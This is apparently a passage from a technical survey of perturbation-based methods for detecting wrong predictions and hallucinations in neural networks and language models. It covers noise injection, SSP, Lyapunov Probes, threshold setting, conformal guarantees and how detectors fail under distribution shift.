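Noise may not be a neutral test, because models can detect it. In the same experiments, Fornasiere and colleagues showed eight models two sentences, perturbed the activations of one and asked which it was. All eight reached an accuracy of about 80% or more once the noise was strong enough, and most reached 100%. In principle, a model could therefore respond to the presence of noise as well as to its effect on the computation, for example by answering more cautiously. That would change the answer entropy for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. Fornasiere and colleagues also asked easy questions unrelated to the perturbation. Each model had a range of noise levels at which it could locate the noise and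 still answered at least 95% of these questions correctly. But the questions had two options and needed only a one-token answer, so they don't show whether noise makes a model more cautious in longer answers. The experiments also did not test uniform noise. The results are a reason to include a control, such as checking whether noise makes a model refuse more often, but they are not evidence that noise injection fails.

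Noise injection misses stable errors, such as a false fact that the model repeats under every noise draw. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) targets these confident errors by adding Gaussian noise to the input embeddings and measuring how much the gradient grows, rather than whether the answer changes.

### Sample-Specific Prompting

SSP needs only one answer to the question. Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Shaking to Reveal*, start from self-evaluation, a method in which the model reads its own answer and then a question asking whether that answer is true or false. The detector uses the probability of "true" as its score. SSP inserts a noise prompt between the answer and this question:

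1. Ask the language model to write a short stylistic sentence that doesn't change the meaning of the answer.
2. Convert the sentence to token embeddings and add an adjustment, which a small trained network computes from the question and answer.
3. Run the language model once with the noise prompt and once without it, and record a middle-layer hidden state each time.
4. Pass both hidden states through a trained encoder, which returns the vectors $z$ and $\tilde z$.
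5. Use $1-\cos(z,\tilde z)$ as the confidence score.

A larger movement counts as evidence that the answer is true. PRO and the robust radius assume the opposite, treating stability as a sign of reliability. Luo and colleagues reason that a model is confident in a true answer because it has supporting evidence, which the noise prompt obscures. They expect the prompt to have less effect on a false answer, which has little supporting evidence.

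That argument partly depends on the starting point. If the probability of "true" is 90% for one answer and 20% for another, the first can fall by 40 points but the second cannot. The answer with the higher initial confidence could therefore move more even if the noise revealed nothing new. SSP measures hidden states instead of probabilities, so this limit doesn't apply to it directly, but its training builds in the same expectation. The loss for each labelled answer is

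$$\ell = \begin{cases} \max\left(0,\ \cos(z,\tilde z) - 0.3\right) & \text{if the answer is true} \\ \max\left(0,\ 0.7 - \cos(z,\tilde z)\right) & \text{if the answer is false} \end{cases}$$

Training pushes the cosine below 0.3 for true answers and above 0.7 for false ones. A cosine of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.2 in either case. Training updates only the encoder and the small network, while the language model stays fixed.

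### Does the language model move, or only the encoder?

Because the encoder learns from labels, it can create a difference in movement that the language model's own hidden states don't have. Suppose the hidden state contains one feature that indicates whether the answer is true and another that indicates whether the noise prompt is present. The encoder could return (0, 1) when both features are present and (1, 0) otherwise. The cosine would then be 0 for true answers and 1 for false ones, even if the noise prompt moved all the hidden states by the same amount. SSP would in effect be an ordinary probe for the first feature.

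Luo and colleagues report two relevant ablations on Llama-3-8B. Removing the encoder lowered the average AUROC from 75.4% to 65.8%, so most of the separation above 50% remains in the language model's own states, though the noise prompt was still trained on labels. Swapping the two targets, so that training rewarded larger movement for false answers, gave an average AUROC of 67.6%. They do not specify whether they also reversed the score. If they did, which seems likely, the encoder can learn a useful difference in either direction. If they did not, true answers moved more even though training rewarded the opposite, which would support their premise.

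The table shows AUROC in per cent, averaged over four question-answering datasets (TruthfulQA, TriviaQA, CoQA and TydiQA-GP). Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT both compare ten sampled answers. The closest baseline is a linear probe, a much simpler classifier, so a clearer test would be to train an encoder of the same size on the unperturbed hidden state alone.

| Detector | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
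|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 61.9 | 59.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| Self-evaluation | 67.3 | 54.5 |
| Linear probe | 71.7 | 68.0 |
| SSP | 75.4 | 72.7 |

SSP had the best average on both models and ranked first in five of the eight combinations of model and dataset. On CoQA, a dataset of conversations about passages of text, SelfCheckGPT did better with both models.

SSP's lead over the linear probe also depends on how Luo and colleagues decided which answers were true. In the table, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each answer with reference answers, and SSP led by 3.7 points on Llama and 4.7 on Qwen. The lead was 0.9 points on Llama and 1.6 on Qwen with BLEURT, a trained measure of text similarity, and 1.8 and 1.0 with ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping words.

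SSP's main strength seems to be that it needs few labels. The results above use 100 labelled question-answer pairs for training. On TruthfulQA with Llama, Luo and colleagues also tried larger training sets:

| Labelled pairs | Linear probe | SSP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68.7% | 73.4% |
| 200 | 72.1% | 73.3% |
| 300 | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| 400 | 74.2% | 74.9% |
| 512 | 76.7% | 77.2% |

SSP's lead falls from 4.8 points with 100 pairs to 0.4 with 512, and the linear probe is ahead at 300. Someone who can label 500 answers therefore has little reason to prefer SSP to the simpler probe, at least on this dataset.

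Writing the noise sentence requires an extra generation, which may be unnecessary. Leaving out the instruction that produces the sentence lowered the average AUROC on Llama only from 75.4% to 75.0%. But using a fixed sentence for every answer lowered the average to 70.9%, so adapting the prompt to each answer seems to help.

### The constraint behind Lyapunov Probes

In dynamical systems, a Lyapunov function is a quantity that never rises as the system moves, such as the energy of a pendulum with friction. Finding one can prove that the system stays near its resting point after a small disturbance. Luan, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to a language model's hidden states in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*. They propose that facts the model knows lie in stable regions, and that false answers mostly arise at the unstable edges of these regions.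 They also propose a third kind of region, stable but outside the model's knowledge, where the model consistently responds that it doesn't know.

Their probe estimates the probability that the model can answer a question correctly. It takes hidden states from three layers, together with a number $\delta$ that measures the size of the perturbation. To create training data, Luan and colleagues replace words, insert random tokens, rearrange sentences and add Gaussian noise to the hidden states, all with gradually increasing strength. They set $\delta = 1-\cos(h,h_\delta)$, where $h$ is the original hidden state and $h_\delta$ the perturbed one. The loss is

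$$L = L_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(V(h,0),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ \frac{\partial V(h,\delta)}{\partial \delta}\right)\right]$$

Here $V$ is the probe's confidence and $y$ is 1 if the model can answer correctly and 0 otherwise. $L_{\mathrm{BCE}}$ is the cross-entropy for these two outcomes. The second term penalises the probe whenever its confidence rises with $\delta$. Training adds this term only in a second stage and gradually increases its weight $\lambda$.

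This constraint describes the probe and not the language model. Because $\delta$ is an input to the probe, a function such as

$$V(h,\delta) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(a(h) - \delta\big)$$

satisfies the constraint for any $a$ and any language model. On an unperturbed state, where $\delta = 0$, it is an ordinary probe. A probe that ignores $\delta$ completely also has no penalty, because its derivative is zero.

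Luan and colleagues check the property by plotting the probe's average confidence against the size of the perturbation. It falls smoothly from 0.80 to 0.50 for Qwen-3-4B and from 0.69 to 0.48 for Llama-3-8B, while the confidence of ordinary probes goes up and down. This confirms that training achieved what the loss rewards, but not that the language model is stable on questions it can answer. One could test that by perturbing a hidden state, running the remaining layers and counting how often the answer changes for questions the model can and cannot answer.

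### Results and ablation

Luan and colleagues report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the detector accepts. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on how common correct answers are. A detector that accepts answers at random scores about the share of answers that are correct. If Falcon-7B gets only a quarter of MMLU's four-option questions right, as it would by guessing, the probe's AUPRC of 25.1% there is no better than chance.

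On four language models, Lyapunov Probes outperformed an ordinary probe by an average of 5.5 points on TriviaQA, 2.0 on PopQA (questions about people and things of varying popularity), 1.5 on CoQA and 0.3 on MMLU. The average gain across the 16 combinations of model and dataset was 2.3 points. The paper's text gives an average improvement of 6.2%, which does not match its table in either absolute or relative terms. On two vision-language models, the gains ranged from 0.6 to 6.2 points.

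The ablation used TriviaQA, where the gains were largest:

| Version | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Lyapunov Probe | 83.09 | 86.46 | 79.47 | 65.52 |
| Without perturbed training data | 82.41 | 82.35 | 79.92 | 65.65 |
| Without the Lyapunov constraint | 78.13 | 82.86 | 74.19 | 62.48 |
| Without two-stage training | 82.00 | 84.80 | 80.58 | 64.27 |
| With one layer instead of several | 77.34 | 82.16 | 77.59 | 60.50 |
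| Ordinary probe | 75.99 | 78.82 | 74.47 | 63.27 |

Removing the perturbed data lowered the score by 4.1 points on Llama-3-8B but by only 0.7 on Llama-2-7B, and it raised the score slightly on the other two models. Luan and colleagues describe these changes as drops of 2 to 4 points, which fits only the Llama-3-8B result. The table includes no standard deviations, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance.

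Removing the constraint had a larger and more consistent effect, lowering performance by 3.0 to 5.3 points. This is odd because the formulas use perturbed states only in the constraint. On three of the four models, the constraint helped nearly as much, or more, without any perturbed data. Training can still compute the derivative with respect to $\delta$ on clean states, so the constraint may act as a general regulariser that keeps the probe from overfitting. In that case, the improvement is only weak evidence about how the language model responds to perturbation. Testing a probe with the same layers and architecture, but trained without perturbed data or an additional input for $\delta$, would help settle this.

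### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Luan and colleagues also trained the probes on TriviaQA and tested them on CoQA and PopQA. The table compares their AUPRC with that of probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Model | CoQA, trained on TriviaQA | CoQA, trained on CoQA | PopQA, trained on TriviaQA | PopQA, trained on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 71.47 | 76.13 | 54.48 | 63.37 |
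| Llama-3-8B | 67.65 | 81.28 | 53.47 | 67.08 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 73.12 | 89.01 | 48.73 | 64.02 |
| Falcon-7B | 47.75 | 66.03 | 39.74 | 61.23 |

Luan and colleagues report a gap of 5 to 16 points between the two kinds of training. That range is correct for three of the models, but for Falcon-7B the gap is 18.3 points on CoQA and 21.5 on PopQA. The transferred probes were still 11 to 35 points better than the best of three confidence scores that need no hidden states, such as the average probability of the answer's tokens.

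These results show that the probes learned something on TriviaQA that is useful elsewhere, but not that the stability constraint is responsible. The comparison lacks an ordinary probe trained on TriviaQA, which might transfer just as well. Ordinary probes trained on the test dataset did better than the transferred Lyapunov Probes in all eight cases. If labels from the intended use are available, training a simple probe on them is likely to help more than adding a stability constraint.

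### Generations, labels and access

The three methods suit different budgets:

| Method | Work for each question | Labels | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | Several complete answers | None for training; some to choose the noise range | Must change hidden activations |
| SSP | One answer, one short noise sentence and two further forward passes | 100 labelled answers in the main tests | Must insert embeddings and read hidden states |
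| Lyapunov Probes | One forward pass on the question, with no answer needed | Labelled questions for training | Must read hidden states from several layers |

None of these methods works through an interface that returns only text. Noise injection is the easiest to try on a new task because it doesn't require training a probe, but it is the slowest to run. Lyapunov Probes need the least computation once trained because they perturb the model only during training. A system can also use them to decline a question before the model starts to answer.

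The three methods can't be ranked from their published scores. All three have results on TriviaQA, but Luan and colleagues report AUPRC while the others report AUROC. Luo and colleagues compare their method with several sampling-based detectors, but not with noise injection. A fair comparison would test all three on the same answers and labels, alongside an ordinary probe and ordinary sampling.

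## Setting the perturbation size, training the detector and choosing a threshold

A developer who has chosen one of these methods still has to fit it to a particular network and task. The following order works for most of them:

1. Name the failure to catch and label examples of it.
2. Choose where to perturb, given the available access to the network.
3. Split the labelled cases into separate parts.
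4. Search for the perturbation size.
5. Fit a classifier if the method needs one, and compare the detector with controls.
6. Set the threshold.
7. Measure the detector once, on cases that no earlier step used.

### Labels and access

For misclassification detection, the labels must come from the network that the detector will be used with, because other networks make different mistakes. For OOD detection, the labels record where each image came from. A developer who confuses the two tasks usually finds out when reviewers report that most of the rejected predictions were correct.

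Open-ended answers also need a grader. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini. They cite an earlier comparison of other models with human graders, in which GPT-4's accuracy estimates differed from the human ones by 4.5 points on average and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 8.7, but they report no such check for GPT-4o-mini. A grader that is off by 4.5 points can't confirm that at most 5% of accepted answers are wrong, so people should grade at least a sample.

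A developer's access to the model limits where a detector can perturb. Perturbing the input along a gradient requires a backward pass through the whole network, while perturbing the final hidden state requires only the output layer. Without gradients, a developer can still try random noise or mild image changes. If the interface returns only text, the developer can only reword the question or sample several answers.

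A perturbation of size zero should reproduce the original output. If it doesn't, the code may have left dropout on or preprocessed the input twice.

### Splitting the data

A detector with a trained classifier needs four sets of cases: one to fit the classifier, one to choose the perturbation size and other settings, one to set the threshold and one for the final test. Near-duplicates, such as several photographs of one object, belong in the same set. Otherwise the test will overstate the detector's performance, and the mistake won't be visible in the results.

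When tuning a detector, the number of errors in the data matters more than the number of cases. Yan and Weng tune their detectors on 20% of the test images, which is 2,000 images for CIFAR-10. Their standard WideResNet misclassifies only about 49 of them. For methods with both a temperature and a step size, they try 180 combinations (15 temperatures and 12 step sizes) and pick the one with the lowest AURC. With so few errors, chance can easily determine which combination that is.

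Their results suggest that this happened. Across three random splits, ODIN's false rejection rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-110 averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 40 points. RR-BS, which needs only a temperature, averaged 17%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The two methods used differently trained networks, so tuning may not explain all of the difference.

### Searching for the perturbation size

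A sensible search starts with sizes that each differ by a constant factor, plus zero. At each size, the developer should record how far the scores move and how many correct and wrong predictions change. Suppose a detector rejects a prediction whenever the perturbation changes the predicted class. Its AUROC is then 50% plus half the difference between the two shares of changed predictions. With hypothetical numbers:

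| Perturbation size | Correct predictions that change | Wrong predictions that change | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0% | 2% | 51% |
| 0.0005 | 10% | 60% | 75% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 100% | 51% |

The smallest step changes almost no predictions and the largest changes almost all of them, so neither separates correct predictions from wrong ones. If the detector uses a continuous score, a step that is too small leaves the ranking of cases unchanged, and the AUROC matches the unperturbed baseline to several decimal places.

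Rounding can also erase a small step. PRO's steps on CIFAR-10 add up to less than half a brightness level, so saving the perturbed image as an 8-bit file would restore the original. In a language model with 4,096 features, a step of length 0.01 changes a typical feature by 0.00016. The bfloat16 format can't represent a change that small in a value near 1.

If the best value lies at the edge of the search range, the range may be too narrow. Chen and colleagues limited PRO to seven steps to save computation. With entropy as the score, their listed settings for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet use all seven, so more steps might have helped. Their listed step size for MSP with a temperature on ImageNet is below their stated range of 0.00005 to 0.01.

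If the range of step sizes includes zero, the search can result in no perturbation. Yan and Weng include zero, which might explain why ODIN and MSP have identical results in their ImageNet test, since the two scores are the same when the step is zero and the temperature is 1.

The best size also depends on the network. Chen and colleagues warn that PRO's best settings may differ between trained models. For MSP, they list a step size of 0.0003 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on CIFAR-100. A developer who retrains the network should repeat the search.

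### Leakage in tuning

Tuning leaks information when it uses something that won't be available in practice. The best-known example is the original ODIN protocol, which tunes the detector separately for each unfamiliar dataset. As Hsu and colleagues describe it, the search tried 21 step sizes on a validation set of half familiar and half unfamiliar data, and kept the one with the best detection rate. A benchmark with eight unfamiliar datasets could therefore use eight different step sizes, although a deployed detector must use the same one for all inputs.

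Tuning and testing on different images from the same source prevents the search from fitting the quirks of particular test images, but the step size is still tuned to a source that the developer could not have known in advance. If images from several unfamiliar sources are available, a better test is to tune on some sources and measure performance on others.

For Generalized ODIN, Hsu and colleagues choose the step size from familiar validation images alone, taking the one that gives them the highest total score after perturbation:

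$$\epsilon^* = \arg\max_{\epsilon} \sum_{x \in D_{\mathrm{val}}} S(\tilde{x}_\epsilon)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_\epsilon$ is the image after a step of size $\epsilon$. The search covers only six sizes, from 0.0025 to 0.08, and needs no class labels. It relies on ODIN's premise that the upward step raises the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones, but doesn't test that premise. The same rule can't tune PRO, because PRO lowers scores, so familiar images would always score highest with no perturbation.

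Their evaluation also has a smaller leak. By their description, they chose the step size using the same familiar images that make up the familiar half of the final test. They compared only six sizes, so the effect is probably slight, but choosing the size on separate images would rule it out.

Their comparison suggests that access to the test source can make a large difference. On a CIFAR-100 network with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the Mahalanobis detector had an FPR@95 of 17.5% when tuned on house numbers and 56.7% when tuned without any unfamiliar images. For ODIN, the figures were 29.4% and 64.7%. Tuning on the test source gave better results in all six comparisons for the Mahalanobis detector and in four of six for ODIN. However, Hsu and colleagues copied the tuned results from an earlier paper, so other differences could contribute to the gap. The Mahalanobis detector also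 used unfamiliar images to learn how much weight to give each layer.

PRO is tuned on the validation set that the OpenOOD benchmark supplies. Chen and colleagues don't say whether this set contains unfamiliar images, which readers need to know to judge how realistic the tuning is. They found that PRO's benefit varied between networks when the underlying score had its own settings, which they attribute to greater dependence on the validation set.

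For CCPS, Khanmohammadi and colleagues selected the classifier's architecture by its loss on 2,000 validation answers, which came from the same question collections as the training answers. They also say they optimised the perturbation distances, but don't say on which data. The validation questions were easier than the training questions. Llama-3.1-8B got 84.4% of the multiple-choice ones right, compared with 67.8% in training. For Qwen2.5-32B, the validation set contained only 172 wrong answers, which leaves little evidence for comparing architectures.

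### Fitting the classifier

PRO and the robust radius need no classifier, but CCPS and most probes do. The means and scales used to standardise the classifier's features should be computed from the fitting data alone. A much higher AUROC on the fitting data than on the tuning data is the usual sign that the classifier has overfitted.

Developers often give rare wrong answers extra weight in training so that the classifier doesn't ignore them. This makes its scores lower than the actual chance that an answer is correct. If 80% of the training answers are correct and the two classes get equal total weight, an answer with an 80% chance of being correct would get a score of 50%. The ranking of answers can stay the same, so AUROC may not reveal the problem, but ECE will. Recalibrating the scores on data with the natural share of errors fixes it.

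### Controls

A good result for the whole detector doesn't show that the perturbation helped. Three controls can test this, provided that they use the same labels, data split and tuning budget as the full detector:

| Control | What it means if the control does equally well |
|---|---|
| The same classifier without the perturbation features | The response to the perturbation adds nothing to the original output |
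| A random direction of equal length | The detector doesn't need the gradient |
| A static probe on the same hidden state | Reading the state works as well as perturbing it |

Removing the 63 perturbation features from CCPS leaves 12 inputs, which makes the network smaller. To keep its size the same, a developer can instead shuffle each perturbation feature across cases before training and testing, which destroys the feature's information. For PRO or ODIN, which have no classifier, the control is to set the step size to zero and retune the temperature.

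The developer draws a new random direction for each case, recomputes every feature and refits the classifier. If the original method moves every pixel by $\epsilon$, moving each pixel by $\epsilon$ with a random sign gives a perturbation of the same length.

A random perturbation can fail because it changes the output too little. With 4,096 features, a random step would typically need a length of 1,280, about 20 times that of the normalised hidden state, to change a logit gap as much as a gradient step of length 20. So if CCPS beats a random direction of equal length, the gradient disturbs the output more efficiently, but this doesn't establish that the response contains information beyond the original logits. Comparing CCPS with the classifier without perturbation features tests that more directly.

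The static probe needs its own check, so that it doesn't fail as the probes in the CCPS study did. One of them, SAPLMA, has about 1.1 million trainable parameters for Llama-3.1-8B. If a probe of that size does no better than guessing on the answers it was trained on, its training was probably faulty.

The full detector and its controls should score the same test cases. The developer can then resample those cases with replacement a few thousand times and recompute the difference in AUROC each time. If the differences often change sign, the test hasn't shown a benefit.

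### Counting passes

The compute a detector needs depends on how many times it runs the network and how much of the network it runs each time. The table compares five-step PRO, CCPS on a 30-token answer and noise injection with ten 30-token answers.

| Method | Forward computation | Backward computation |
|---|---|---|
| PRO | 6 full passes, including the original prediction | 5 full passes |
| CCPS | 1 pass over the prompt and answer, plus 150 uses of the output layer | 30 gradients through the output layer only |
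| Noise injection | 10 complete generations, or 300 tokens | None |

A backward pass to the input takes about as much computation as a forward pass if it skips the gradients of the weights, so PRO takes about 11 times as much computation as the plain prediction. Chen and colleagues' published algorithm also computes a gradient after the last step, which an implementation can leave out.

CCPS can skip the extra pass over the prompt and answer if the system saves the hidden states during generation. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gradient and five perturbations then add about 40% to the computation for each token, which over the whole answer is equivalent to generating 12 more tokens. Noise injection adds the equivalent of 300 tokens, but it can generate its ten answers in parallel, while PRO has to run its steps one after another.

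Published counts of forward and backward passes also need checking. Yan and Weng count one forward and one backward pass for a softmax score with an ODIN-style input step, which seems to omit the forward pass on the perturbed image. With that pass included, this baseline needs as many passes as RR-Fast.

If a system will reject low-confidence cases anyway, it can save computation by perturbing only the cases whose confidence before perturbation is high enough to accept.

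### Choosing the threshold

The developer can choose the threshold to suit what the user needs to control. If reviewers can handle 100 cases a day, the developer can set it so that the detector rejects about that many. If the score is a calibrated probability that the answer is correct, the developer can set the threshold from the costs of errors and reviews. When an accepted error costs 20 times as much as a review, accepting an answer is worthwhile only if its chance of being wrong is below 1/20, so the threshold is 95%. A robust radius must be converted to a calibrated probability before this rule applies.

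Many users care most about the error rate among accepted answers. Let $\pi$ be the share of all answers that are correct, and let the detector accept a share $a_c$ of correct answers and $a_w$ of wrong ones. The selective risk is then

$$R = \frac{(1-\pi)\,a_w}{\pi\,a_c + (1-\pi)\,a_w}$$

Suppose a developer tests a threshold on 800 correct and 200 wrong answers, and the detector accepts 95% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers when half are wrong, first with the same acceptance rates and then with the rate for wrong answers raised to 60%.

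| Correct / wrong answers | Accepted correct | Accepted wrong | Wrong among accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 / 200 | 760 | 80 | 9.5% | 160 |
| 500 / 500 | 475 | 200 | 29.6% | 325 |
| 500 / 500, weaker detector | 475 | 300 | 38.7% | 225 |

The error rate among accepted answers rises from 9.5% to 29.6% even though the detector separates correct and wrong answers as well as before. The number of rejected answers doubles, which the developer can notice without labels. But if the detector also starts accepting more wrong answers, rejections increase less and the error rate among accepted answers reaches 38.7%.

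Accuracy can differ this much between tasks in practice. Llama-3.1-8B answered 84.4% of the CCPS validation questions correctly but only 34.4% of the harder MMLU-Pro questions. If a detector accepted 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones on both sets, 7.2% of accepted answers would be wrong on the validation set and 44.6% on MMLU-Pro. A developer should therefore label a sample from a new task before using a threshold on it.

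### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use labelled calibration cases to choose a threshold that guarantees an average error rate on new cases, for any network or score. They assume that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Cases drawn independently from one unchanging source satisfy this assumption.

To reject at most 5% of correct answers, the developer sorts the scores of $n$ correct calibration answers and sets the threshold $\tau$ to the $k$-th lowest, where $k$ is $0.05(n+1)$ rounded down. With 199 correct answers, $k$ is 10. If there are no ties, a new correct answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so it falls below $\tau$ with probability 10/200, or 5%.

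Conformal risk control extends this to other losses, provided that they are bounded and never increase as the threshold rises. One such loss is 1 if an answer is both wrong and accepted, and 0 otherwise. From a fixed list of candidate thresholds, the developer takes the lowest $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}[\text{answer } i \text{ is wrong and } C(x_i) \geq \tau]}{n+1} \leq \alpha$$

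The chance that a new answer is both wrong and accepted is then at most $\alpha$. With 1,000 calibration answers and $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold may accept at most 49 wrong answers, because $(1+49)/1001$ is just under 5%.

This is a share of all answers, like the quantity behind AUGRC, and is smaller than the selective risk. In the example with 800 correct answers, 8% of all answers are wrong and accepted, but 9.5% of the accepted ones are wrong. The simple rule can't control selective risk directly, because raising the threshold sometimes removes a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones, which increases the risk.

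Whether each guarantee still holds after the data changes depends on what changed. If wrong answers become more common and correct answers keep the same distribution of scores, the limit on rejecting correct answers still holds, but the limit on accepted errors does not. In the example, accepted errors rise from 8% to 20% of all answers, and to 30% if the detector also gets weaker.

The guarantees are also averages, so they can fail for a particular subject or group of users while holding overall. They hold even with a poor detector. If 20% of answers are wrong, a detector that assigns scores at random can keep accepted errors at 5% of all answers by rejecting three-quarters of the answers. A developer should therefore always report how many answers the threshold accepts. The calibration cases must be separate from those used to fit or tune the detector, because otherwise their scores aren't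 exchangeable with the scores of new cases.

### The final measurement

Once the threshold is fixed, the developer can use the test set to estimate an upper limit on the selective risk. Suppose the detector accepts 840 independent test answers and 80 are wrong. The observed risk is 9.5%, and the exact binomial upper limit is about 11.4% at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that at most 1% of accepted answers are wrong, the developer would need at least 299 accepted answers with no errors.

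These limits hold for one threshold chosen in advance. A developer who compares 20 thresholds on the same cases can keep the overall confidence at 95% by calculating each limit with 99.75% confidence, but this makes every limit looser. If the developer changes the perturbation size because of a disappointing result, the test set has become tuning data and the next measurement needs new cases.

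## How detectors fail under distribution shift and deliberate manipulation

A detector can do well in its final test and still fail in use, because new inputs rarely match the ones its developer collected. It can fail in four main ways, which move the confidence scores in different directions:

| Failure | Change in the confidence scores | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold drift | All scores rise or fall together | Higher scores let more wrong answers through; lower scores make the detector reject more correct ones |
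| Unfamiliar but correct | Correct predictions on changed inputs score too low | The detector rejects them |
| Stable errors | Some wrong answers score as high as correct ones | The detector accepts them |
| Loss of ranking | Correct and wrong answers overlap more, or swap places | AUROC falls towards 50%, or below it |

A new threshold can repair drift, while the other failures need a better score.

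### Scores that drift past the threshold

Suppose a detector accepts answers that score at least 0.5. Two correct answers score 0.7 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.35 and 0.3. If every score falls by 0.3 on new data, the detector rejects all four answers. If every score rises by 0.3, it accepts all four. In both cases the correct answers still rank above the wrong ones, so the AUROC stays at 100% even though the threshold no longer separates them.

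Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured this drift for 19 confidence scores for language models. They set each threshold on 500 questions to catch a target share of the wrong answers, then applied it to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. They averaged the difference between the target and the share actually caught over all targets from 0% to 100%. Thresholds that caught no wrong answers at any target would be off by 50 percentage points on average.

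The table shows some of the results for Llama-3-8B, in percentage points. The threshold came from TriviaQA itself, from another set of factual questions, or from the mathematics problems in GSM8K.

| Score | Threshold from TriviaQA | From Natural Questions | From GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Average token log-probability | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Self-Detection | 8.2 | 8.6 | 11.3 |
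| SAPLMA (static probe) | 4.6 | 2.9 | 14.2 |
| Self-evaluation | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| INSIDE (hidden states of several answers) | 4.0 | 9.6 | 29.5 |

Self-Detection, the only score in the table that perturbs the input, rewords the question and compares the answers. Its error grew little when the threshold came from other data, but the error was already the second highest of the 19 on TriviaQA's own questions. This may be because a handful of rewordings produces only a few distinct scores, which leaves few thresholds to choose from.

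These errors don't show whether scores rise or fall, and they cover only the wrong answers. The direction depends on the shift. In *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection*, Park, Hong and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on a narrow range of data and then gradually changed one attribute. A network trained to tell men from women in photographs of 26-year-olds became less confident as the faces got younger. A network for hand X-rays became less confident as the images got brighter. But a classifier trained to separate positive from negative book reviews written in 2005 became more confident on later reviews, up to 2014.

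MSP and ODIN therefore had AUROCs below 50% when detecting the later reviews. A threshold fixed on the 2005 reviews would accept more and more of them, whether or not the network had classified them correctly. ODIN perturbs its input, so perturbation alone doesn't prevent the problem. In plots of the network's features, the later reviews moved away from the decision boundary, which suggests a detector based on flip distance would also have rated them more reliable.

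Thresholds set on one dataset sometimes work on another. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on LongFact and applied them to FactScore, both tests of long factual answers. Risk stayed broadly in line with the targets, especially the stricter ones, although the trade-off between risk and coverage got worse. The two tests are similar, however, and the results are averages over several models, so deviations in opposite directions could cancel out.

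### Correct predictions that look unfamiliar

A drawing of a dog differs from the photographs a classifier trained on, but "dog" is still the right label. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced tests in which a detector should accept such images if they show known classes. The benchmark paper *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) also covers this setting and gives the example of a blurry dog, which a classifier should still recognise.

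Many detectors flag altered images of known classes more readily than images of new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared detectors' scores on photographs of new classes with their scores on ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted photographs of known classes, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of known classes. Scores were generally lower on both of these sets than on the new classes, and a lower score marks an image as less familiar. ODIN had the same bias in Hsu and colleagues' test with drawings.

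Suppose a classifier labels 700 of 1,000 drawings correctly, and a detector rejects 90% of the drawings whether or not the label is right. If the detector also accepts nearly all photographs, it scores very well on a test of separating drawings from photographs. But when it is used to catch wrong predictions on the drawings, it rejects 630 correct predictions along with 270 wrong ones.

Rejecting changed inputs can still be useful. Park and colleagues point out that a hospital would want to know about unusually bright X-rays so that staff could adjust the machine. The right response also depends on whether the classifier's label is correct. If the classifier labels a drawing of a dog as a cat, a detector of new classes should accept the drawing, but a detector of failures should reject the prediction.

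### False answers that survive repetition

Asking a question again can't expose a false answer that the model gives every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected such errors from four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They classed a false answer as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning. They compared these with an equal number of errors that varied between samples. The table shows AUROC, averaged here over the four models and two question sets, SciQ (science) and TriviaQA.

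| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 88.2% | 46.3% |
| Token probabilities | 75.4% | 56.3% |
| Self-evaluation | 78.8% | 66.4% |
| Static probe, trained on the other set of questions | 88.6% | 74.9% |
| Static probe, trained on the same set | 90.9% | 80.7% |

The way Tan and colleagues selected the errors almost guarantees the result for semantic entropy. If they used the same 15 samples to select the errors and to calculate entropy, every repeated error would have an entropy of zero, so no correct answer could have lower entropy and the AUROC couldn't exceed 50%. The drop for the probes is more informative because their scores don't depend on agreement between samples.

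On SciQ, Tan and colleagues found that the number of varying errors fell sharply as models grew, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of a larger model's errors, so a detector that relies on disagreement would catch a smaller share of the total.

Taking more samples is also of limited use. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the share of samples that agree with the most common answer as a confidence score. Taking 20 samples instead of 5 improved the Brier score in 19 of 21 tests, but with the model gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA it worsened from 0.127 to 0.141. When the most common answer is wrong, taking more samples only gives a more precise estimate of how often the model produces that answer.

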